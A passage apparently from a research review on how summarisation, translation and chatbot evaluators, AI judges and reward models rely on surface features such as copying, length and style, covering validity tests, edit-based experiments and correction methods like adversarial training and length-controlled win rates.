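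Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide spurious features into two types based on how likely removing the feature is to change the label (its probability of necessity) and how likely adding it is to produce the label (its probability of sufficiency). A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. Word overlap in language inference is high on necessity but low on sufficiency. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing one of the shared words usually breaks the entailment. But "The doctor paid the actor" shares just as many words and isn't entailed. A model therefore has to use overlap together with other information.

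Copying in summaries doesn't fit neatly into either type. A sentence copied whole from the article is nearly always faithful, but a summary can be faithful without any long copied phrases, so high density isn't necessary for faithfulness. An evaluator could reasonably give full marks to an exact copy, but could not reasonably mark down an accurate paraphrase or overlook one changed word in a long copied passage.

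The type of feature also determines which test makes sense. If the feature is irrelevant, researchers can change it and check that the score stays the same. If it is necessary, they must hold it constant and change something else, and the result depends on what they change. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that had high word overlap but no entailment. It was right on 93.6% of pairs from an ordinary dataset and 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also requires more grammar, such as understanding the passive, so the lower figure reflects both reliance on overlap and difficulty in reading unfamiliar constructions.

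### Discriminant validity

Correlating an evaluator's scores with a surface feature is a check of what psychologists call discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that the test agrees with independent measures of the same trait. Discriminant validity means that it does not correlate too highly with measures of traits from which it should differ. The usual validation of an evaluator against human scores covers only convergent validity.

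Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary, had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other. Their average correlation with parts of a general mental alertness test was 0.33, even when the parts compared covered different skills. The three parts were supposed to have social intelligence in common, but they agreed more with a test of something else. DAE has a similar problem, since it agrees more with density than with human faithfulness scores.

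Campbell and Fiske warn against interpreting such correlations mechanically, because unreliable measures and a narrow range of scores lower some correlations more than others, and related traits ought to correlate. They recommend including traits that should be independent. For a faithfulness evaluator, one such trait could be the amount of bold text. A high correlation with bold text would be harder to justify than one with density, since formatting has no obvious connection with faithfulness.

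They also recommend measuring each trait by at least two methods, because scores from the same method can agree for reasons unrelated to the traits. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, presumably because of a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises both ratings.

AI judges and the people used to validate them may both have halo effects. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied Campbell and Fiske's method to a 17-system version of *SummEval*. One of the evaluators was G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to rate a single quality. Its coherence score had a Kendall's τ of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. That difference amounts to about seven of the 136 pairs of systems, so it could be due to chance. More convincingly,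 G-Eval's scores for different qualities often correlated above 0.70.

The experts had trouble separating coherence from relevance too. The τ between the same expert's coherence and relevance scores was 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the agreement between different experts on coherence (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating a single quality. If so, a surface feature that tracks relevance could match a coherence evaluator simply because the human coherence scores partly measure relevance.

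### When the baseline fails

Campbell and Fiske point out that evidence of discriminant validity can show only that a test differs from the particular measures researchers compared it with. Likewise, an evaluator that clearly beats a trivial baseline may still be using a surface pattern that the baseline misses.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two versions of SNLI. The first contains three copies of every example, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, because each hypothesis appears once with every label. A model that also receives the premise can read the answer from it.

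A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they hid the label more carefully in the second version. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

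Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither sentence alone reveals the answer. Both partial-input baselines can fail even though a model could label every example correctly by memorizing nine combinations.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a real pattern of this kind in SNLI. They gave a BERT model the hypothesis and one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 70.1% for the hypothesis alone, so the model with the extra word solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in the training data often smile at cameras.

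Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a person. Schwartz and Stanovsky might call it a reasonable default, since people facing a camera usually smile. Either way, the model could solve the example without knowing what the boy in the premise was doing, and the hypothesis-only baseline did not reveal this.

Word overlap is a pattern of the same kind. It depends on both the article and the summary, so a model that receives only one of them cannot measure it. Both partial-input baselines could therefore fail on a dataset where density does as well as a trained evaluator. Durmus and colleagues suggest that each research community agree on a standard set of spurious correlates to compare against. This would make it harder to leave out an inconvenient baseline, but an evaluator could still rely on a feature missing from the set.

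## Testing reliance by changing the text

To check whether an evaluator relies on a surface feature, researchers can test it on texts where the feature's usual correlation with the target property is absent or reversed. They can also edit a text so that only the feature or only the target property changes, then compare the scores before and after.

The first design needs only existing outputs and human scores. Durmus and colleagues used it in their test on the abstractive and faithful systems. The second design needs new texts, but it compares each text with an edited copy, so differences between articles and writers can't distort the result.

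Suppose an article says "The factory will close in March. The warehouse will expand in May." The starting summary is "The factory will shut in March", which has a density of 2.2. The table gives an edited summary for each combination, with its density in brackets, and how a sound faithfulness evaluator should respond:

| | Still faithful | No longer faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of copying | The same summary again (2.2): no change | "The factory will reopen in March" (2.2): score falls |
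| More copying | "The factory will close in March" (6.0): no change | "The factory will expand in May" (3.0): score falls |

An evaluator that measured only density would give the same score for both edits in the top row and a higher score for both in the bottom row. "The factory will expand in May" is the most informative edit, because a sound evaluator's score should fall while density rises. An edit that added an error and reduced copying would be useless, since the score and density would both fall. Scoring the same summary twice helps because an AI judge's rating can vary from run to run, and a change smaller than that variation means little.

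### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace used the first design. Their small classifier estimates from surface features the probability that people labelled a summary as factual. Its confidence is the distance of that probability from 0.5. They sorted summaries into three groups:

- Easy: the classifier is right, and its confidence is in the top 80%.
- Medium: its confidence is in the bottom 20%, whether it is right or wrong.
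- Hard: the classifier is wrong, and its confidence is in the top 80%.

They then tested six evaluators on each group. QuestEval generates and answers questions, and SummaC-Conv tests entailment. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained specifically to score text. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate factual consistency. All six had their highest AUROC on the easy summaries and did worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply, while the newer evaluators did better on the medium group but still performed poorly on the hard one.

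Reliance on surface features would produce this pattern. The classifier has an AUROC of exactly 1 on the easy group and 0 on the hard group, because the summaries are sorted by whether it classifies them correctly. An evaluator that partly uses the same features should therefore do worse on the hard group.

But an evaluator that ignored those features might also do worse on the hard group. Unfaithful summaries in this group look faithful on the surface. For example, one might copy a long passage and change a single word, an error that careful readers can also miss. Faithful summaries in this group tend to be loose paraphrases, which are harder to check against the article.

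Wrong labels are also more common in the hard group. Suppose 5% of the human labels are wrong at random and the classifier is correct on 80% of summaries. If we leave out the medium group, about 17% of the labels in the hard group would be wrong, compared with about 1% in the easy group. An evaluator that never made a mistake would then appear 99% accurate on easy summaries and 83% accurate on hard ones.

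Having careful annotators relabel the hard summaries would remove much of this problem. Checking whether an evaluator's AUROC on the hard group is below 0.5 would also help. Difficulty and random labelling errors normally pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas a value clearly below that means the evaluator tends to score unfaithful summaries above faithful ones, as the surface classifier does. Wrong labels affect every evaluator, so they probably don't explain why QuestEval fell further than MiniCheck. But the larger drop doesn't show that QuestEval relies more on surface features, because a weaker evaluator would also have more trouble with difficult cases.

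### Factual corrections and harmless rewording

Ramprasad and Wallace's second experiment avoids most of these problems by editing the summaries. They took faulty summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which people had corrected each error with as few changes as possible. Correcting an error should raise the summary's score. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways meant to preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences and replacing words with synonyms. The score should barely change after these edits.

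Only GPT-4o-mini consistently passed both tests. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after factual corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite added negation without changing the meaning, for example by replacing "mistakenly believed" with a wordier "did not realize". Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so a few of these score changes may reflect real errors.

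One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the article to a faulty summary. For most evaluators, though not QuestEval or GPT-4o-mini, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Some increase is reasonable if faithfulness means the share of statements that the article supports. If one of a summary's two statements is false, adding a true one raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3. But correcting the false statement raises it to 1, so the correction should still raise the score more.

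SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck also gave summaries higher scores when Ramprasad and Wallace appended stock sentences with no factual content. Scores rose by about 0.1 to 0.15 points, similar to the gain from a factual correction, while GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. Because they based the wording on phrases common in high-scoring summaries, the experiment shows that a developer could exploit this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries benefit from it. They acknowledge that the altered summaries may be unlike the evaluators' training data, but reply that people use these evaluators on arbitrary summaries.

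GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, each with two summaries. One summary repeated the false claim, and the other stated the real fact, which the altered article did not support. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. It seems to have sometimes judged the summary by information from its training instead of by the article, which no surface baseline would have revealed.

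Some of the increase could also come from the altered articles, if they kept traces of the original fact. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges of question answering by editing the source passages and keeping the answer, tries to prevent this. A language model picks one fact the answer depends on, rewrites every passage that states or implies it, and removes clues to the original. The researchers then use five checks to exclude faulty rewrites.

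### Stability and sensitivity

Most tests of AI judges check only that harmless edits leave the verdict alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that this is half of what a valid judge must do, and measure two probabilities for a judge J:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T_h x)] \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T_s x)]$$

T_h is an edit that leaves the correct verdict the same, and T_s is an edit that changes it. S measures the judge's stability under T_h, and R measures its sensitivity to T_s. A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, so researchers need to report the two numbers separately.

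Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Mistral-Small 3.2, used as a judge, gave the same score to 93% of 300 research proposals, even though its written comments were specific to each proposal. It would probably have appeared very reliable in a test that used only harmless edits.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, seven judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims made them broader, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", and others made them more confident, such as by removing "may". Three annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, decided whether each edit made the claim go beyond its evidence.

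Chen and colleagues had each judge give a graded score and chose the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so that they could compare the judges at a similar level of stability. With S at 0.90 or higher, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. The judges therefore missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered the verdict, though on average they still changed their verdicts about six times as often for substantive edits as for harmless ones. Changes of format, tone or word order altered 3% to 8% of verdicts, while removing a hedge altered 21% and extending a claim to another field altered 44.5%. The low sensitivity is partly due to the requirement for high stability, because a cut-off that catches more substantive changes usually reacts to more harmless ones too.

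R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote 493 pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer separately. The verdicts differed in 55.5% of pairs, but this included 17.8% in which the judge failed the answer that met the criterion and passed the one that didn't, leaving only 37.7% in the right direction. Both models are small and old, so current judges would probably do better, but the result is a good reason to count only changes in the right direction.

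### Replacing the source

Researchers can also replace the source and leave the translation unchanged. A good translation won't match the new source, so an adequacy evaluator should score it much lower. Comparing average scores before and after the change avoids the problem with the correlations in Sun and colleagues' shuffled-source test.

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, did this with 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions. Their three evaluators take a source, a translation and a reference. For each translation, they replaced either the source or the reference with one from another example in the same language pair. The average scores were:

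| Evaluator | Original | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 1.3 |

COMET's score fell by 0.042 when it was given the wrong source and by 0.435 when it was given the wrong reference, over ten times as much. The wrong reference had the larger effect on 99.5% of the translations. XCOMET-XXL depended much more on the source. For MetricX, the ratio between the two effects varied with the direction of translation, from an average of 1.68 into English to 0.99 out of English.

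Because these evaluators also take a reference, the results illustrate the method but do not show whether reference-free evaluators use the source. When COMET receives the wrong source, the correct reference still agrees with the translation and can still support a high score, whereas a reference-free evaluator has only the source to compare with the translation. Gain and colleagues argue that the source should count for more than the reference even when both are available, because adequacy means preserving the meaning of the source.

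They also caution that an evaluator can react to a changed source without understanding it. A randomly chosen source is usually about something else, so an evaluator could detect the mismatch from names or the general topic. A stricter test would require the evaluator to compare meanings, for example by replacing *Die Fabrik schließt im März* ("The factory will close in March") with a German sentence that differs only in saying that the factory will expand.

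Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, ran a similar test on translations of speech. They shuffled the source transcripts and correlated the new scores with those from the correct transcripts. On TED talks, the average correlation was 0.98 for COMET and 0.58 for MetricX. On speeches from the European Parliament, the averages were 0.98 and 0.51. The versions of COMET and MetricX in this test also use a reference.

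COMET's scores therefore kept almost the same pattern whichever source it received. A correlation would not reveal an equal drop in every score, but Gain and colleagues' test shows that the average drop was also small.

A wrong source changed MetricX's scores much more than a missing one. On the TED talks, scores from a version that does not use the source had a correlation of 0.94 with the normal scores, compared with 0.58 for scores with shuffled sources. This suggests that MetricX responds to an obvious mismatch, but that its usual score depends mostly on the reference. A large response to a wrong source can therefore exaggerate how much an evaluator uses the correct one.

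### When a rewrite changes more than one feature

Language models can cheaply rewrite thousands of answers to be longer, friendlier or more technical, but they usually change more than the prompt asks for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes rewrites that change exactly one feature as intractable, and uses language models to approximate them.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although the prompt asked it to change nothing else. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. This comparison would suggest that the reward model dislikes reviews that begin with a vowel.

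Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time to restore the feature, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. If y has the feature, the estimated effect of the feature on the reward r is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where Re(y, 0) is y rewritten without the feature and Re(·, 1) puts it back. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again and had no typos. Its reward was −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. When Reber and colleagues increased the number of typos, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

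The method is provably unbiased if two assumptions hold. The unwanted changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the reward must add to the feature's own effect without interacting with it. Correcting typos probably meets the first assumption, since GPT-4o does it either way.

When applied to real reward models, the method estimated a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. But length is a difficult case for their first assumption. A model tends to add information when it lengthens an answer and remove information when it shortens one. Because these changes are opposite, the second rewrite doesn't cancel them, and the estimate may still combine the effects of length and content.

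Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with edits meant to add length without changing the claim. In 67.4% of the first batch of 46, a majority of annotators judged that the claim had changed. The language model had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't. A filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more fully changes a claim, so Chen and colleagues excluded all the length edits. Tests that pad an answer and assume its quality stays the same may have this problem without anyone noticing.

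An edit can also have an effect just because something changed. Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap between the scores of old and new versions of AI judges would shrink if both versions received the same facts about each research proposal. For one pair of Qwen models, the gap shrank from 0.32 to 0.24 standard deviations, but a list of irrelevant facts in the same format shrank it to 0.15. Without this placebo, they could easily have attributed an effect of the format to the content of the facts. A placebo for a length test might be a paraphrase of about the same length, written by the same model.

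*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people react to edits. It uses Reber and colleagues' method to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Four reward models and three AI judges chose between the versions, as did three people for each pair.

The models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of cases, but this is weak evidence of bias because people usually preferred the lists too. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for vague answers and for jargon. The AI judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people were split about evenly. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the three people in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since another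 three people could easily have reached a different majority.

These studies all start with a feature the researchers suspected. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead had language models propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each proposal with two edits. Adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. Requiring both results guards against rewrites that improve any answer, because such a rewrite would also raise the reward in the second test.

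Across three reward models, GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. He et al. then trained smaller models on the results of such edits, and proposals from the best one for each reward model passed 41% to 48% of the time. A failure can mean the explanation was wrong or the rewrite was poor, so the true share of correct explanations may be higher. Even so, a difference that seems to explain a high score often does not affect the score when someone edits the text.

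## Correcting evaluators and test sets for surface features

Developers who find that an evaluator relies on a surface feature can train it to ignore the feature, adjust its scores afterwards, or change the test set so that relying on the feature no longer improves the evaluator's results. Any of these methods can overcorrect, because a good evaluator's scores often correlate positively with a surface feature.

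In the earlier example of answers that mix useful content and padding, an evaluator that measures content perfectly has a correlation of 0.71 with length. Fitting the straight line that best predicts its scores from length, then subtracting those predictions from the scores, reduces this correlation to zero but also lowers the correlation with content from 1 to 0.71. The corrected evaluator penalizes padding, so it can score a short answer above a longer one that has more content.

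### Training an evaluator against density

Durmus and colleagues trained a faithfulness evaluator in a way that discourages it from using density:

1. Electra, a language model similar to BERT, turns the article and summary into a vector.
2. One output layer uses the vector to predict whether the summary is faithful, and another uses it to predict the summary's density.
3. Both output layers learn in the usual way, by reducing their own errors.
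4. The density predictor's gradient changes sign before it reaches Electra. Electra therefore learns to produce vectors from which faithfulness is easy to predict and density is hard to predict.

In symbols, each training step changes Electra's parameters θ to

$$\theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{faith}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{density}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

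where the L terms are the two prediction errors, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the reversed gradient. Durmus and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1.

They used FactCC's automatically altered sentences as training data, which may itself encourage reliance on density. Replacing the tenth word of a copied 20-word sentence with a word that isn't in the article cuts its density from 20 to about 9, so lower density suggests that a sentence was altered.

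As a control, they trained FactCC-Electra on the same data without the density predictor. The two accuracy columns show how often each evaluator ranked pairs of summarization systems in the same order as people did:

| | Correlation with density | All systems | Abstractive and faithful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial evaluator | 0.28 | 85.27% | 59.20% |
| FactCC-Electra | not reported | 77.85% | 27.70% |
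| FactCC | 0.59 | 78.87% | 38.26% |
| DAE | 0.76 | 80.39% | 37.88% |

The improvement seems to come from the density predictor. Switching from BERT to Electra does not explain it, since FactCC-Electra did worse than the original FactCC. Almost all of the gain over the control was in the abstractive and faithful group, where the adversarial evaluator ordered about nine more of the 28 pairs correctly. On the other 92 pairs, both were right about 93% of the time.

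A correction for density should help most in this group, but the group has only eight systems, and the control did unusually badly on them. About one time in seven, two unrelated random orderings of eight systems would differ by nine or more in the number of pairs they order correctly.

The lower correlation with density is also hard to interpret. Density correlates at roughly 0.38 with human faithfulness scores on this data, so even a perfect evaluator would correlate with it somewhat. Durmus and colleagues do not report how well the adversarial evaluator agrees with people on individual summaries, which would help show whether the training also removed useful information.

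### Reward models that separate length from quality

ODIN, a 2024 method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), splits the reward into a quality score and a length score, then discards the length score when training the chatbot. A simpler method balances the training data so that length no longer predicts which answer people preferred.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested both on WebGPT and compared them with their own method, ALBM. They reported failures separately for questions where people preferred the longer answer:

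| | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer answer preferred | Failures, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced training data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN both lowered accuracy, and ODIN ended up only about two points above the length rule's 55.7% in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

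ALBM lets the importance of length depend on the question, since a request for an explanation may call for a longer answer than a narrow factual question does. Its reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_l(x,y)$$

where training pushes the quality score r_q to be uncorrelated with length and the length score r_l to be highly correlated with it. The weight w(x) depends only on the prompt.

These accuracies measure agreement with annotators, who may themselves have favoured longer answers. The corrected model could therefore have been right in some of its extra failures on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues also trained chatbots with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare them with a chatbot trained on the ordinary one. ALBM's chatbot won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data chatbot won 25% and lost 45%. These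 results support ALBM, but length may have affected them too, because GPT-4o may also prefer longer answers and the balanced-data chatbot's answers were 37% shorter than before its training.

Some newer reward models penalize length. For school maths problems, *One Bias After Another* compared an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words), then with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose it less often when it was wordy. Wordiness alone would not justify choosing an incorrect solution, but the language model that wrote the wordy versions may also have added mistakes.

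One of these newer models is the Skywork model whose reward had a correlation of 0.267 with length on RewardBench 2. A developer who knew only that correlation might add a length penalty and make the problem worse.

The paper's own correction works for a preference in either direction. It finds the average difference p between the model's internal vectors for wordy and concise correct answers, scaled to length 1, and removes that direction from every answer's vector h:

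$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% across five models. The paper counts this as no meaningful loss, but its five-point margin is about as wide as the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

All these methods require someone to name the feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the model's internal vector into two parts and computing the reward from only one. They use a reversed gradient to remove information about human preferences from the other part. They report that the reward became less sensitive to length, but it is not obvious why the reversed gradient would achieve this. Length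 often predicts which answer people prefer, so removing preference information from the unused part should push length into the part that determines the reward. A separate penalty on how much information the reward part can hold may counteract this.

### Length-controlled win rates

Anyone who uses a commercial language model as a judge usually can't retrain it, but can still adjust its scores. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both chatbots' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

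$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ_m is the general quality of chatbot m, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. Δ_x is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is the effect of length. The tanh function limits the influence of very large differences.

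At equal length, Δ_x is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the remaining predictions:

$$\text{LC} = 100 \cdot \text{mean}_x\; \sigma(\theta_m + \psi_m \gamma_x)$$

For example, suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, φ_m is 1, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The answer's predicted chance of winning is 59% with the length term and 40% without it.

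The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed and compared these answers with its usual ones. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Across 38 chatbots, the adjustment also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the judge favoured length more than Arena voters did. But the voters may also favour long answers, so the adjusted score could still be biased towards length.

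The regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. If a chatbot's longer answers win because they contain more information, φ_m absorbs some of that advantage. The regression also could not separate the effect of length from the chatbot's general quality if the chatbot's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount.

The adjustment also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with the raw 3.7%. Limiting the size of φ_m reduced the prediction to 12.2%.

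The AlpacaEval software still reports length-controlled win rates by default, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses them as its main measure. Controlling for length can reverse a comparison. In results listed by *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), a chatbot trained with the CPO method had a higher raw win rate than one trained with the RRHF method, 36.4% to 31.6%, but its answers were 23% longer. With length control, the CPO chatbot scored lower, 34.1% to 37.9%.

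Other evaluations now use similar adjustments. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled scores from Arena-Hard-v2, another chatbot benchmark with a built-in length adjustment. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies AlpacaEval's regression to judgments of translations. The adjustment changed win rates by only one or two points, probably because translations of the same text differ little in length.

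*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that the correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena applies to AlpacaEval's default judge and baseline, and may not hold for others. It also points out that the standard error the software gives for the length-controlled win rate, at most 0.26 points in that paper, describes the fit of the regression and not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The standard error for the raw win rate was up to 1.9 points.

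### Balanced test sets and published baselines

Researchers can also change how they test the evaluator instead of changing the evaluator itself, as WMT did by comparing translations of the same source. To control for length, they can give equal weight to pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

The two invented judges described earlier both agreed with people on 65% of pairs, but one did much worse when people preferred the shorter answer. If pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one get equal total weight, that judge's agreement falls to 60%, while the evenly accurate judge stays at 65%. The agreement from always choosing the longer answer falls from 60% to 50%.

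Balancing works poorly if one group is small. Dubois and colleagues averaged two AlpacaEval win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. This average had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but cutting GPT-4's bad answers short raised its score by 40.8 points, because a handful of answers could then determine half the score. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) instead used matching, rechecking its AlpacaEval results on prompts where the two answers' lengths differed by no more than 25%. Matching needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it discards data, and the remaining prompts may be unusual.

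RM-Bench, a 2025 test set for reward models, deliberately varies the style of its answers. *Patterning in Practice* explains that the set contains each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard ones. A reward model that ignores style should do about equally well on all three groups.

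An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Reweighting the training pairs with the paper's method changed the scores to 73.6%, 69.1% and 56.6%. The model became less dependent on style, but no better at comparing answers written in the same style.

The correction also removed some valid signal. On safety questions that a chatbot should answer, Normal accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. The styles match in those comparisons, so losing a style cue cannot explain the drop. The method had given low weight to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. Training on those pairs favored longer responses, but it also favored helping over refusing. Restoring their original weight reduced the drop from 16.8 to 4.5 points and kept the improvement on Hard.

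Some benchmarks now list trivial baselines alongside evaluators. WMT's 2025 competition included two of the sentinels, and *HalluScan* (2026) includes constant scores. RM-Bench can expose reliance on length without a length baseline, but a baseline would still help with features it doesn't vary, such as flattery.

### When reliance moves to another feature

Surface features often correlate with each other, so an evaluator that can no longer use one may rely more on the others. Durmus and colleagues report the adversarial evaluator's correlation with density but not with coverage or length, so it could have come to rely more on either of those.

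*Reward Bias Substitution* looked for such a shift in a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, trained with a Skywork reward model. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

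The researchers conclude that the chatbot began to earn reward through confidence instead of length. This is plausible because reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. But the shorter answers also had less room for doubts or reasoning, which could explain some of the change even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher.

They also tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward and length, then subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the mean absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now had negative correlations, three of them larger in absolute value than before the correction. The curve had removed a relationship between prompts but introduced a preference for short answers within them. In training,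 a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation overstated the correction's success.

The paper proves that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. The proof uses four chatbots with the same reward model, correction and test results. The chatbots start with different habits, so training leads them to different answers, and the correction succeeds for some and fails for others.

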